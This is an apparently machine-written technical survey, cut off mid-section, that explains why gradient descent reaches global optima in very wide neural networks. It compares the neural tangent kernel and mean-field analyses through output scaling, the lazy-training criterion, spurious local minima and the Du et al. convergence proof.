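# Convergence of Gradient Descent to Global Optima in Infinitely Wide Neural Networks: The Neural Tangent Kernel and Mean-Field Analyses Compared

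## Wide networks, gradient descent and the meaning of a global optimum

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to make the function's outputs match a set of examples. Nearly all training uses some form of gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the error fastest. If the error is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the weights, classical theory guarantees that gradient descent finds the lowest possible error. For neural networks the error is not convex, so gradient descent could in principle stop at a poor solution, but in practice large networks often reach an error close to zero on their training examples.

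Since 2018 two bodies of theory have explained this for very wide networks. In the kernel (or lazy) analysis, the weights of a wide network barely move, so training is almost a linear problem. In the mean-field analysis, the neurons move freely, and the theory tracks their distribution. Both lead to theorems in which gradient descent reaches a global optimum, but under different conditions and with different trained functions.

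### The network, the loss and the algorithm

Both analyses are easiest to follow for a network with one hidden layer, which the literature calls a two-layer network because it has two layers of weights. It takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and computes

f(x) = s · [a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + a_mσ(w_m·x)].

Each term in the sum is a neuron, and the number of neurons, m, is the width. Neuron j has d input weights, the vector w_j, and one output weight a_j. The activation function σ is a fixed non-linear function of one number. The most common choice is the ReLU, σ(z) = max(z, 0); the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is a smooth alternative. The factor s is the output scaling, 1/√m in the kernel analysis and 1/m in the mean-field analysis. Bach and Chizat (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks*, stress that no two neurons share a parameter, which is no longer true with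 more hidden layers.

The training data are n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (x_n, y_n). When y is a number to predict, the usual loss is the square loss, ½(y − f(x))². When y is a class label, −1 or +1, it is usually the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y f(x))), which is small when f(x) is far from zero and has the same sign as y. The training loss L is the average loss over the n examples.

Gradient descent on the loss L repeats the update θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the vector of all the weights and η is the step size. As η shrinks to zero, the path of the weights approaches a smooth curve that solves dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). This limit is called gradient flow, and most of the proofs start from it because it is easier to analyze. Along the flow the loss changes at the rate −‖∇L(θ)‖², so it never rises, and it stops falling only where the gradient is zero.

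### Convex in the function, not in the weights

The square and logistic losses are convex in the output. If we average the outputs of two functions f and g, the loss of the averaged function on each example is therefore at most the average of their losses. The same holds for the training loss, so it is a convex function of f.

Averaging the weights is a different operation. Consider a single ReLU neuron with a one-dimensional input, s = 1, and one training example, x = 1 and y = 1. Its output on that example is a · max(w, 0). The weights a = 2, w = ½ fit the example exactly. Swap them, to a = ½, w = 2, and the fit is again exact. But the average of these two solutions is a = w = 1.25, which gives an output of about 1.56 and a square loss of about 0.16. A bowl cannot have zero loss at two points and a positive loss halfway between them. (Averaging the two functions gives the output 1, and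 the loss stays at zero.)

The swap works because a ReLU neuron computes the same function when we multiply its input weights by c > 0 and divide its output weight by c. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes this symmetry and a more general one, the freedom to reorder the neurons in a layer. A network with m different neurons has m! orderings, all with the same loss. Yet Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) note in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* that the straight line between a trained network and a reordered copy tends to cross a high loss barrier.

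The loss need not be convex even close to a solution, as the one-neuron example shows. Its solutions lie on the curve a·w = 1, and the midpoint of any two of them, however close together, lies off the curve and has positive loss. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) make the general argument in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*. Fitting n examples exactly with p weights means solving n equations in p unknowns. When p is larger than n, the solutions typically form a curved surface of dimension p − n, and the loss is not convex in any neighbourhood of a point on it. Extra width therefore doesn't make the loss convex in the weights, even locally, so a proof of convergence has to rely on some other property.

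### Where gradient descent can stop

A stationary point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient of the loss is zero. It is a local minimum if no nearby setting has a lower loss, and a global minimum if no setting has a lower loss. A local minimum that is not global is called spurious. A saddle is a stationary point from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

The single neuron has global minima, a saddle and spurious local minima. Every point with a·w = 1 and w > 0 is a global minimum. The point a = w = 0 is a saddle with loss ½, because the loss falls if both weights increase and rises if w increases while a decreases. If w is negative, the neuron outputs zero on the example, and still does after any small change in the weights. The loss there is constant at ½ and the gradient is zero, so every such point is a spurious local minimum. Gradient descent that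 starts at one never moves.

This also gives the simplest reason to expect width to help. If each of m neurons independently starts with a positive or negative w with equal probability, the chance that all of them are inactive on this example at the start is 2^(−m). A wide network therefore almost always starts with at least one active neuron, though that alone does not guarantee that training reaches a good solution.

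### Training loss and population loss

A global optimum is defined relative to a loss, and two losses matter here. The training loss can't be negative, so a network that reaches zero training loss has reached a global optimum of it (NYU Tandon, *Optimizing wide networks*, lecture notes, 2022). The population loss is the expected loss on a fresh example from the distribution that produced the data. It measures prediction, and its minimum can be above zero. If y equals a true function of x plus random noise, the lowest possible population square loss is half the variance of the noise, which the true function attains. A network with zero training loss has fitted the noise in its n examples along with the signal.

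Suh and Cheng (2024), in *A Survey on Statistical Theory of Deep Learning*, describe experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which networks fitted noisy labels on CIFAR-10 images perfectly and still predicted respectably on new images. Many different functions fit the same n examples, so a proof that training loss goes to zero does not show that the population loss is small. If the algorithm uses a fresh example at every step, its steps follow the gradient of the population loss on average. Bach and Chizat explain that with small steps, the limit is gradient flow on the population loss.

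With the logistic loss, there may be no global minimum to reach. Take a linear predictor f(x) = θ·x and suppose the data are separable, meaning that some vector u gives every example the correct sign: y_i(u·x_i) > 0 for all i. The loss is positive at every finite θ, but along θ = cu it tends to zero as c grows. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, give a short proof that there is no stationary point either. Every example contributes a negative term to the derivative of the loss in the direction u, so the gradient cannot vanish. Gradient descent with a small enough step therefore never converges to a finite θ. After t steps, the loss falls towards zero like 1/t, while the length of θ grows like log t.

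Separable data are the normal case for large models. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) explains that if the n input vectors are linearly independent, some θ satisfies θ·x_i = y_i for every i, whatever the labels are. Similarly, once a two-layer network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying all its output weights by a growing constant drives the logistic loss to zero. For this loss, "convergence to a global optimum" means that the loss approaches its lowest possible value while the weights grow without bound.

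### Bad local minima in ReLU networks

The silent neuron is a rather artificial example. Whether gradient descent gets stuck in spurious minima in more realistic networks was an open question until *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) settled it for a simple case. The paper used a teacher-student set-up, in which a fixed network, the teacher, produces the labels and a second network of the same form, the student, learns from them. The teacher was a sum of k ReLU neurons with output weights equal to 1 and orthonormal input weight vectors. The inputs were Gaussian, and the student trained directly on the population loss, so a failure could not be due to a shortage of data. Zero loss was attainable because the student could copy the teacher.

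Safran and Shamir proved that spurious local minima exist when teacher and student both have k neurons, for every k from 6 to 20. They had no formula for the minima, so they used gradient descent to find candidates. At each one they checked, in arithmetic with guaranteed precision, that the gradient was almost zero and that the loss curved upwards in every direction. They then used a bound on the third derivatives to show that a true local minimum lay within a tiny distance, and the loss there was too high for it to be global. In the minimum at k = 6, five student neurons are each close to a teacher neuron, and the sixth points roughly away from the remaining one.

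They also counted how often gradient descent ended in such a place, with 1,000 random starts for each pair of widths.

| Teacher neurons | Student of equal width | One extra neuron | Two extra neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.6% trapped | 0.1% | none found |
| 15 | 80.3% trapped | 10.1% | none found |
| 18 | 90% trapped | 36.9% | none found |

At k = 20 with equal widths, the share was 94%. Non-convexity is thus a practical obstacle even in a clean problem, though a little extra width removes most of it, at least at these sizes.

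Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, showed how adding a neuron can turn a spurious minimum into a saddle. They replaced one neuron with two that point in the same direction and add up to the original. This leaves the network's function unchanged but lets the two neurons move separately, and they proved that the loss can then decrease. The proof needs a condition on the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors, which they checked numerically.

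Splitting does not account for everything. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, sorted the minima into families by how many student neurons point away from their teachers. The remaining neurons tilt to compensate, which cancels the gradient and holds the wrong-way neurons in place. With a 17-neuron teacher and 10,000 starts, the share of runs reaching the global minimum rose from 13% at equal width to 59% with one extra neuron and 99.6% with two. The paper's optimizer comparison gives only 77.5% for plain gradient descent with two extra neurons, so the 99.6% figure is not firm. One extra neuron eliminated the family with a single wrong-way neuron, but families with two or more remained, in forms that splitting cannot produce.

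Width alone does not, in general, remove every spurious local minimum. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, using a teacher with three neurons and two-dimensional inputs, and checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean. In their example, the population loss has a spurious local minimum for every student width from three upwards. The minima at larger widths come from splitting a neuron into copies that share a direction, and in this example the split network is still at a local minimum. The example lies outside the case that Safran and colleagues studied, because three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles.

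Still, a bad minimum matters only if gradient descent reaches it from a realistic initialization, and Zimmermann and colleagues make no claim about whether it does. In Bach and Chizat's own simulations, a student with 5 neurons could miss the optimum for a 4-neuron teacher, while students with 20, 100 and 1,000 neurons found it. A convergence theorem needs to account for the path from a random initialization, with width as one factor.

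### Kernels

Some models avoid this difficulty, and the kernel analysis shows that a wide network behaves like one of them, a kernel predictor. A positive definite kernel is a symmetric function k(x, x′) such that, for any inputs x₁, …, x_n and any numbers c₁, …, c_n, the sum of c_i c_j k(x_i, x_j) over all pairs is at least zero. Any inner product of features, k(x, x′) = Φ(x)·Φ(x′), is positive definite, because the sum is then the squared length of the vector c₁Φ(x₁) + … + c_nΦ(x_n). The value k(x, x′) can be read as a measure of similarity between inputs, and a kernel predictor is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, f(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + … + α_n k(x, x_n). It can be nonlinear in x, but it is linear in the coefficients α, so the training loss is convex in them. If the n × n matrix of values k(x_i, x_j) is invertible, some choice of α fits every label exactly.

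If we freeze the input weights w_j of a two-layer network at random values and train only the output weights a_j, the network is linear in the trained weights, with features σ(w_j·x), and the loss is convex. As the width m grows, the inner product of the feature vectors at x and x′, divided by m, converges to a fixed kernel, the average of σ(w·x)σ(w·x′) over the random choice of w. In an ordinary network, the input weights are also trained and the loss is no longer convex. We then need to know which conditions on the width, the initialization, the data and the training time guarantee that gradient descent reaches a global optimum, and which of the many optima it reaches.

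## How output scaling produces two different infinite-width limits

Training the input weights makes the loss non-convex. How much this matters for a wide network depends on how far those weights move, which the output scaling largely determines. The network's output is α(m) times the sum of the terms a_jσ(w_j·x), where α(m) is the scaling s written as a function of the width m. The kernel analysis uses α(m) = 1/√m, and the mean-field analysis uses α(m) = 1/m. Both scalings shrink to zero as m grows, but the two networks approach different limits.

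### How far each neuron has to move

Suppose the weights of every neuron start at independent random values of order 1 with mean zero, and training has to raise the output on some input by 1. If each neuron moves a distance δ in the direction that raises its own term a_jσ(w_j·x), that term grows by roughly δ, leaving out a slope that does not depend on m. The output grows by α(m)·m·δ, so each neuron has to move about

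δ = 1/(m·α(m)).

In a network with m = 10,000 neurons, 1/√m scaling gives α(m) = 0.01, and each neuron has to move only about 0.01. That is around 1% of its starting size, so it keeps responding to almost the same inputs. Under 1/m scaling, α(m) is 0.0001 and each neuron has to move about 1, which is comparable to its starting size and can make it respond to quite different inputs.

In a network of 10,000 neurons, tiny moves can change the output while every neuron stays almost as it was. The initial terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum is only about √m = 100. Gradient descent then moves the neurons so that their contributions add up, and 10,000 moves of 0.01 also make 100. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes this as positive interference between very small parameter changes.

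Each scaling needs its own learning rate. The gradient with respect to one neuron's weights contains the factor α(m), so a step of size η moves a neuron by about η·α(m) and changes the output by about η·m·α(m)². To make the output change independent of width, η has to be of order 1/(m·α(m)²), which is constant under 1/√m scaling and proportional to m under 1/m scaling. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) lists the same two rates. With a constant rate and 1/m scaling, a step at width 10,000 would change the output by about 0.0001. Some mean-field papers, such as *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2019), instead leave the factor 1/m out of the update rule, which has the same effect as a rate proportional to m.

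The table gives the orders of magnitude at m = 10,000, with an intermediate scaling for comparison.

| | α(m) = 1/√m | α(m) = 1/m^(3/4) | α(m) = 1/m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at initialization | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Learning rate | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Distance each neuron moves | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Distance the whole weight vector moves | 1 | 10 | 100 |

### A criterion for lazy training

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, turned this kind of estimate into a criterion for any smooth model. Let w be the vector of all the weights, w₀ its initial value, and h(w) the model's outputs on the data. The linearized model is

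h̄(w) = h(w₀) + Dh(w₀)(w − w₀),

where Dh is the derivative of the outputs with respect to the weights. Every smooth model follows its linearization at the very beginning of training. Chizat and colleagues call training lazy if the two paths stay close until training stops. This happens if the loss falls a long way before the derivative Dh has changed much, so they compared the two changes over a single gradient step.

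Let F(w) be the loss. The step is w₁ = w₀ − η∇F(w₀), and for small η the loss falls by about η‖∇F‖². As a fraction of its starting value, it changes by

η‖∇F‖² / F.

The same step has length η‖∇F‖. If D²h is the second derivative of the model, Dh changes by at most η‖∇F‖·‖D²h‖ over that length, which as a fraction of its starting size is

η‖∇F‖·‖D²h‖ / ‖Dh‖.

Lazy training requires the first fraction to be much larger than the second. The factor η‖∇F‖ cancels, and the condition becomes ‖∇F‖/F ≫ ‖D²h‖/‖Dh‖.

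For the square loss, F = ½‖h(w₀) − y*‖², where y* is the vector of target outputs. The gradient has size about ‖Dh‖·‖h(w₀) − y*‖, so ‖∇F‖/F is about 2‖Dh‖/‖h(w₀) − y*‖. Substituting this and dropping the 2 gives

κ = ‖h(w₀) − y*‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖² ≪ 1.

The first factor is the distance the outputs must move to reach the target. Dividing it by the slope ‖Dh‖ gives roughly the distance the weights must move. Multiplying that by the curvature ‖D²h‖ gives the change in the slope along the way, and dividing by ‖Dh‖ again gives this change as a fraction of the original slope. When κ is small, the model can therefore reach the target before its derivative changes noticeably.

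The derivation covers one step and assumes the gradient is as large as the slope permits. For longer training with the square loss, Chizat and colleagues proved that after the equivalent of K gradient steps, the outputs of the model and its linearization differ by at most K²κ times the initial error, if κ is computed from the largest slope and curvature near w₀. With κ = 0.0001, the bound is 1% of the initial error after 10 steps, but 100% after 100 steps. A small κ is sufficient for lazy training but not necessary.

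### Why 1/m is the critical scaling

For a two-layer network, we can estimate each factor of κ from the width. Chizat and colleagues assumed a smooth activation and independent neurons whose terms average to zero at initialization.

- The initial output is a sum of m terms that largely cancel, so its size is about √m·α(m). The distance to the target is at most this plus ‖y*‖.
- The squared slope adds up over the neurons without cancelling, so ‖Dh‖² is about m·α(m)².
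- The neurons share no parameters, so no second derivative mixes two of them. The curvature of the whole network is then that of its most curved neuron, at most a constant times α(m).

Putting these together, and treating ‖y*‖ as a constant, gives their bound on the average of κ:

κ is at most of order m^(−1/2) + (m·α(m))^(−1).

The first term comes from the random initial output and vanishes as width grows under any scaling. The second comes from the distance to the target and equals the distance δ that each neuron has to move. At m = 10,000, the bound is about 0.02 under 1/√m scaling and about 1 under 1/m scaling. At m = 1,000,000, it falls to 0.002 under 1/√m scaling but stays near 1 under 1/m scaling. Whenever m·α(m) grows without limit, κ goes to zero and the network becomes lazy. This condition first fails at 1/m scaling, where m·α(m) stays constant.

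An upper bound that stays near 1 does not prove that the neurons move, but other results place the boundary there. Yu and Spiliopoulos (2020), in *Normalization effects on shallow neural networks and related asymptotic expansions*, studied the scalings 1/m^γ for γ between ½ and 1, with a smooth bounded activation and a fixed data set. Their learning rates, summed over the steps, match the rule above. They proved that for every γ strictly between ½ and 1, the distribution of the neurons in the infinite-width limit does not change during training, and the outputs evolve under a fixed tangent kernel (the inner product of the network's parameter gradients at two inputs). The only difference from γ = ½ is that the initial output is zero in the limit instead of random. At γ = 1 the neurons move, and the limit is an equation for their distribution.

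Yang and Hu proved a more general dichotomy for networks of any depth whose activation is tanh or a smoothed ReLU. Their result covers every output scaling, initialization and learning rate that is a power of the width, provided the number of training steps does not grow with the width. If training neither blows up nor stalls as the width grows, the limit either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both. They also showed that a feature-learning limit must have zero output at initialization, which matches the first row of the table.

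The boundary is sharp only in the infinite-width limit, and *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (Karkada, 2024) explains that at any finite width, behaviour changes smoothly between the two ends. Convergence to the limit can also be slow. In Yu and Spiliopoulos's expansion, the leading correction to the fixed-kernel prediction shrinks like m^(−(1−γ)) for γ above ¾. With γ = 0.9 and 10,000 neurons, that factor is still about 0.4, so a network that is lazy in theory may be far from lazy at a realistic width.

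### Lazy training at any width

The definition of κ does not involve width. If we multiply a model's output by a constant α, both Dh and D²h scale by α, so the ratio ‖D²h‖/‖Dh‖² scales by 1/α. If the initial output is zero, the distance to the target does not change, so κ also scales by 1/α.

Theorem 2.2 of Chizat and colleagues makes this precise. It concerns gradient flow on the loss of the scaled model αh, divided by α². The division keeps the outputs moving at a speed that does not depend on α. Assume that h(w₀) = 0, that h is differentiable with a locally Lipschitz derivative (one that changes at a bounded rate near any point), and that the loss has a Lipschitz gradient. Fix a training time T. Then, as α grows:

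- the weights stay within O(1/α) of their initial values up to time T;
- the weights stay within O(1/α²) of those of the linearized model;
- the outputs stay within O(1/α) of those of the linearized model.

The proof first bounds how far the weights move. Along a gradient flow, the integral of the squared gradient can't exceed the starting loss, which here is a constant divided by α². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the weights move at most √T times the square root of that loss, which is O(1/α), so the tangent kernel changes by only O(1/α). The gap between the true and linearized outputs therefore grows at a rate of at most C₁/α + C₂ × (the gap). Since the gap starts at zero, it remains O(1/α). The hidden constant can grow exponentially with T. Strictly speaking, the smoothness assumption also excludes ReLU networks.

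The loss need not be convex, and the model need not be wide or even a neural network. Scaling up the output can thus make training lazy at any width. *Demystifying Lazy Training of Neural Networks from a Macroscopic Viewpoint* (2024) notes that most earlier work used width to control laziness. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), a 200-neuron network with output scaling α/200 learned from a three-neuron teacher. With α = 0.1, the neurons grew and gathered around the teacher's directions. With α = 30, about twice the value that gives 1/√m scaling at this width, they hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

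A lazy model may still fail to reach a global optimum, because it behaves like a linear model, and a linear model with too few parameters cannot fit all the data. Chizat and colleagues proved that, under a strongly convex loss, a lazy model with too few parameters converges to a local minimum that is generally not global. A network can therefore be lazy without being wide, but it still needs width to fit the data well.

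The effect of a fixed multiplier also depends on width. Take a network with 1/√m scaling and multiply its output by 0.01. With 10,000 neurons, the total factor is 0.0001, which equals 1/m. With a million neurons, it is 0.00001, ten times larger than 1/m, and each neuron needs to move only about 0.1. Karkada warns that varying the width while holding the multiplier fixed unintentionally moves an experiment from one regime towards the other. Consistent with this, *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) found experimentally that the multiplier separating the two regimes shrank as 1/√m, so the total output scaling at the crossover shrank as 1/m.

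Mei and colleagues added a scale parameter to the mean-field dynamics and showed that, with a suitably scaled initialization, kernel behaviour appears early in training and full mean-field behaviour later. When the scale parameter is large, the loss can fall during the early, nearly linear phase.

### An objection to the scale explanation

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, dispute that rescaling explains why wide networks become linear. Under 1/√m scaling, each weight moves by about 1/√m, but the whole weight vector moves a distance of order 1 at every width, as the table shows. In Theorem 2.2, the total movement instead shrinks to zero. The theorem also requires an initial output of zero, whereas the networks in the kernel analysis start with outputs of order 1.

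Their own explanation is that the curvature vanishes. They worked this out for a network with one hidden layer, one-dimensional inputs and fixed output weights of ±1. Its matrix of second derivatives is diagonal with entries of order 1/√m, so the matrix's norm is also of order 1/√m, while the gradient's norm stays of order 1. The tangent kernel therefore changes by only O(1/√m) within any fixed distance of the initial weights.

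Part of this disagreement comes from how the scaling is written. A network with 1/√m scaling is a network with 1/m scaling whose output is multiplied by √m, so widening it does raise its scale relative to the critical one, and the two accounts give the same κ. But the curvature argument also shows that a network isn't necessarily linear just because each weight barely moves, though people often infer this. Liu and colleagues showed that if a wide network has a non-linear activation on its output, the individual weights may still move very little, yet the tangent kernel changes during training. This is consistent with the criterion, because applying a curved function to the output adds a second-derivative term as large as the squared slope, so κ no longer falls with width.

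### Initialization variance

A model is positively homogeneous of degree q if multiplying all its weights by λ > 0 multiplies its output by λ^q. For example, a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms has degree 2 when both layers train. In a positively homogeneous model, multiplying the initial weights by λ has the same effect on κ as multiplying the output by λ^q. Chizat and colleagues concluded that such networks become lazy as the variance of the initialization increases, provided that the initial output stays bounded.

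A two-neuron network trained on the example x = 1, y = 1 is enough to show this. With initial weights a₁ = w₁ = w₂ = τ and a₂ = −τ, the two terms cancel and the initial output is zero. The squared slope is 4τ² and the curvature is 1, so κ = 1/(4τ²). The flow has an exact solution because the product w₁w₂ stays constant during training.

| Initial size τ | κ | Final w₁ | Final w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
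| 0.1 | 25 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.27 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 10.025 | 9.975 |

All three networks fit the example. From the small start, one neuron grows tenfold and the other nearly vanishes. From the large start, both change by a quarter of one percent. This small change depends on the two neurons' initial outputs cancelling. A single neuron with a = w = τ has initial output τ², and its κ approaches ½ rather than zero as τ grows. To make the initial output zero in larger networks, Chizat and colleagues either paired neurons with opposite output weights or subtracted the initial output from the model.

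The relative scale of the layers at initialization matters as well as the overall variance. In the same example, if both input weights start at 10 and the output weights start at 0.1 and −0.1, each neuron computes the same function as it did with τ = 1, but κ drops from 0.25 to 0.005 because the slope with respect to the output weights is now much larger. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) reports that the relative scale of the layers also affects whether training is lazy in deep linear networks, which have no activation function.

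### The standard parametrization

Deep learning software usually puts no factor in front of the sum and makes the initial weights small. PyTorch's default gives the output weights a variance proportional to 1/m, so at width 10,000 each weight is about 0.01 in size. The initial output is of order 1, as under 1/√m scaling, but the gradients differ. According to Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, the regime depends on initialization scale, learning rate and width together. In this case, the learning rate determines it.

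The derivative of the output with respect to a_j is σ(w_j·x), which contains no small factor. A step of size η therefore moves every output weight by about η and changes the output by about η·m. At width 10,000, a step size of 0.1 would change the output by about 1,000. Yang and Hu proved that, at any depth, the step size must shrink at least as fast as 1/m for the outputs to stay finite in the limit, and that the network is then in the kernel regime.

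In the two-layer case with η = 1/m = 0.0001, each output weight moves by about 0.0001, or 1% of its size, and together these moves change the output by about 1. Each neuron's input weights have a gradient proportional to its output weight a_j, so they move only about 0.000001. The hidden layer is therefore nearly frozen, and training is close to the convex problem of fitting output weights to fixed random features. Yang and Hu's alternative, the maximal update parametrization, changes the scales so that every layer learns features in the limit.

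This theorem also concerns the infinite-width limit. Karkada trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in the standard parametrization, and training diverged once the network was wide enough. He had to raise the learning rate to 1, ten times the rate in his other experiments, to see this at practical widths. Training was stable at moderate widths and learning rates, and he suggests that such networks may behave more like feature-learning networks than lazy ones.

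## Why training converges when the tangent kernel stays fixed

Lazy training makes a network behave like its linearization, but a linear model with too few parameters still can't fit the data. The kernel analysis proves that a wide network's training loss goes to zero by tracking the network's predictions on the training examples instead of its weights.

### The equation for the predictions

Let f_i be the network's output on the training input x_i, and let r_i = f_i − y_i be its error. We use the loss ½(r₁² + … + r_n²), a sum instead of an average, which makes gradient flow n times faster and changes nothing else. *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks* (Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau, 2019) uses the average, so its formulas have t/n where ours have t.

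The gradient of ½r_k² is r_k∇f_k, so under gradient flow the weights θ move according to

dθ/dt = −(r₁∇f₁ + … + r_n∇f_n).

By the chain rule, the output on x_i changes at the rate ∇f_i · dθ/dt. Substituting the first equation gives

df_i/dt = −(K_i1 r₁ + … + K_in r_n), with K_ik = ∇f_i · ∇f_k.

The labels y don't change, so for all n examples together

d(f − y)/dt = −K(t)(f − y).

The n × n matrix K(t) is the tangent kernel on the training inputs. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the name in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. The entry K_ik is large when a change of weights that raises the output on x_k also raises the output on x_i.

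This equation is exact for any differentiable model at any width. The lecture notes from NYU Tandon begin with the linear model f(x) = w·x, for which K_ik = x_i·x_k stays constant throughout training and the errors are r(t) = exp(−Kt) r(0). In a neural network, the gradients depend on the weights, so K changes during training and the equation is no longer linear.

As a matrix of inner products, K never has a negative eigenvalue. If λ_min(t) is its smallest eigenvalue, then

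d‖r‖²/dt = −2 r·K(t)r ≤ −2λ_min(t)‖r‖².

If λ_min(t) stays above a positive constant throughout training, the error falls to zero exponentially, even though the loss is not convex in the weights.

### Two training inputs

The kernel has a simple form for a two-layer ReLU network with 1/√m scaling, output weights fixed at +1 or −1, standard normal initial input weights, and inputs of length 1. The gradient of the output with respect to w_j is a_j x/√m if neuron j is active on x, and zero otherwise. Since a_j² = 1,

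K(x, x′) = x·x′ × (the fraction of neurons active on both x and x′).

A neuron is active on x when w_j lies in the half-space on the same side as x. If the angle between x and x′ is φ, their half-spaces overlap in a wedge of angle π − φ, out of a full turn of 2π. As the width grows, the kernel at initialization therefore approaches

K∞(x, x′) = x·x′(π − φ)/(2π).

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, base their analysis on this formula.

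For two training inputs at an angle of 60°, the kernel matrix has diagonal entries of ½ and off-diagonal entries of ½ × ⅓ = 1/6. Its eigenvalues are ½ + 1/6 = 2/3, with eigenvector (1, 1), and ½ − 1/6 = 1/3, with eigenvector (1, −1). If the kernel stays fixed, the sum of the two errors decays as exp(−2t/3) and their difference as exp(−t/3).

Suppose the labels are 1 and 0 and both predictions start at 0. The second prediction starts out correct, but it rises at first because raising the output on the first input also raises it on the second. It peaks at 0.125 at t ≈ 2.1, when the first prediction is 0.625, and then falls back towards 0 while the first continues towards 1.

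The closer the inputs, the harder it is to separate them:

| Angle between the inputs | Off-diagonal entry | Eigenvalues | Time for the sum of the errors to shrink tenfold | Time for the difference to shrink tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 60° | 1/6 | 2/3 and 1/3 | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| 0.1 radian (5.7°) | 0.482 | 0.982 and 0.018 | 2.3 | 126 |
| 0° | 1/2 | 1 and 0 | 2.3 | never |

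The last row is the case of two identical inputs. The network must give both the same output, so if their labels are 1 and 0, the difference of the errors stays at −1. The sum of the errors still goes to zero, so both predictions converge to ½, the average of the labels. The loss converges to ¼, which is the global minimum because no function can give one input two different values. With these labels, the zero eigenvalue keeps the loss above zero, but training still converges to a global optimum. If the two inputs have the same label, the difference of the errors is zero from the start and the loss goes to zero.

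### The proof

In a real network the kernel moves, so we cannot simply read off the decay from K∞. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved convergence for the ReLU network above. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The kernel at initialization, K(0), is close to its infinite-width limit K∞.
2. The smallest eigenvalue of K∞, which we call λ, is positive.
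3. No neuron moves far during training.
4. K(t) stays close to K(0), so its smallest eigenvalue stays above λ/2.
5. The squared error ‖f − y‖² therefore falls at least as fast as exp(−λt).

Each entry of the kernel at initialization, K(0), is an average over m independent neurons, so it typically differs from its limit by an amount of order 1/√m. With 10,000 neurons and two inputs at 60°, the off-diagonal entry is 0.167, give or take about 0.002. Changing a symmetric matrix shifts its smallest eigenvalue by at most the norm of the change. Du and colleagues choose m large enough that, with high probability, K(0) is within λ/4 of K∞, so its smallest eigenvalue is at least 3λ/4.

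The smallest eigenvalue λ of the limiting kernel K∞ depends on the data and the activation, not on the width. Du and colleagues proved that λ is positive if no two inputs are parallel. For each input x_i, let g_i(w) be x_i if w·x_i ≥ 0 and zero otherwise. The entries of K∞ are the averages of g_i(w)·g_k(w) over random w, so λ can be zero only if some combination c₁g₁(w) + … + c_n g_n(w), with coefficients that are not all zero, vanishes for almost every w. Because no two inputs are parallel, some w lies on the boundary w·x₁ = 0 but on no other input's boundary. As w crosses the boundary there, the sum jumps by c₁x₁, since every other term stays constant nearby. But the sum is zero on both sides, so c₁ = 0. The same argument shows that every other coefficient is zero, so λ must be positive.

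The random initialization also matters. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, gives an example with a tanh activation in which every neuron starts at w = 0. The kernel is then the matrix of inner products x_i·x_k, which is singular whenever there are more examples than input dimensions. With Gaussian weights, Zhu estimated λ to be between 0.048 and 0.066 for 16 random points on the unit sphere in 8 dimensions.

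**How far the neurons move.** Under gradient flow, neuron j moves at a speed of at most (|r₁| + … + |r_n|)/√m, which is at most √(n/m)·‖r‖. If the squared error decays as exp(−λt), then ‖r‖ decays as exp(−λt/2), and integrating the speed over all time gives a total distance of at most

R′ = 2√n ‖r(0)‖ / (λ√m).

The initial error ‖r(0)‖ does not grow with the width, so R′ shrinks like 1/√m. (Du and colleagues' own bound lacks the factor 2, because their proof applies the decay rate of ‖r‖² to ‖r‖. The correction changes only a constant in the width condition.)

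**How much the kernel changes.** The ReLU kernel changes only when a neuron switches on or off for some training input. A neuron that has moved by at most R can have switched for input x_i only if w_j·x_i started between −R and R. Since w_j·x_i starts as a standard normal variable, the probability of this is at most about 0.8R. Each kernel entry involves two inputs, so on average it changes by at most 1.6R, and the whole matrix changes by at most 1.6n²R in norm. For some R of order λ/n², the kernel therefore stays within λ/4 of K(0) with high probability, however the neurons move within that radius. This R does not depend on the width. For a smooth activation, the kernel changes gradually as the neurons move, and a similar bound holds.

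### Why the argument is not circular

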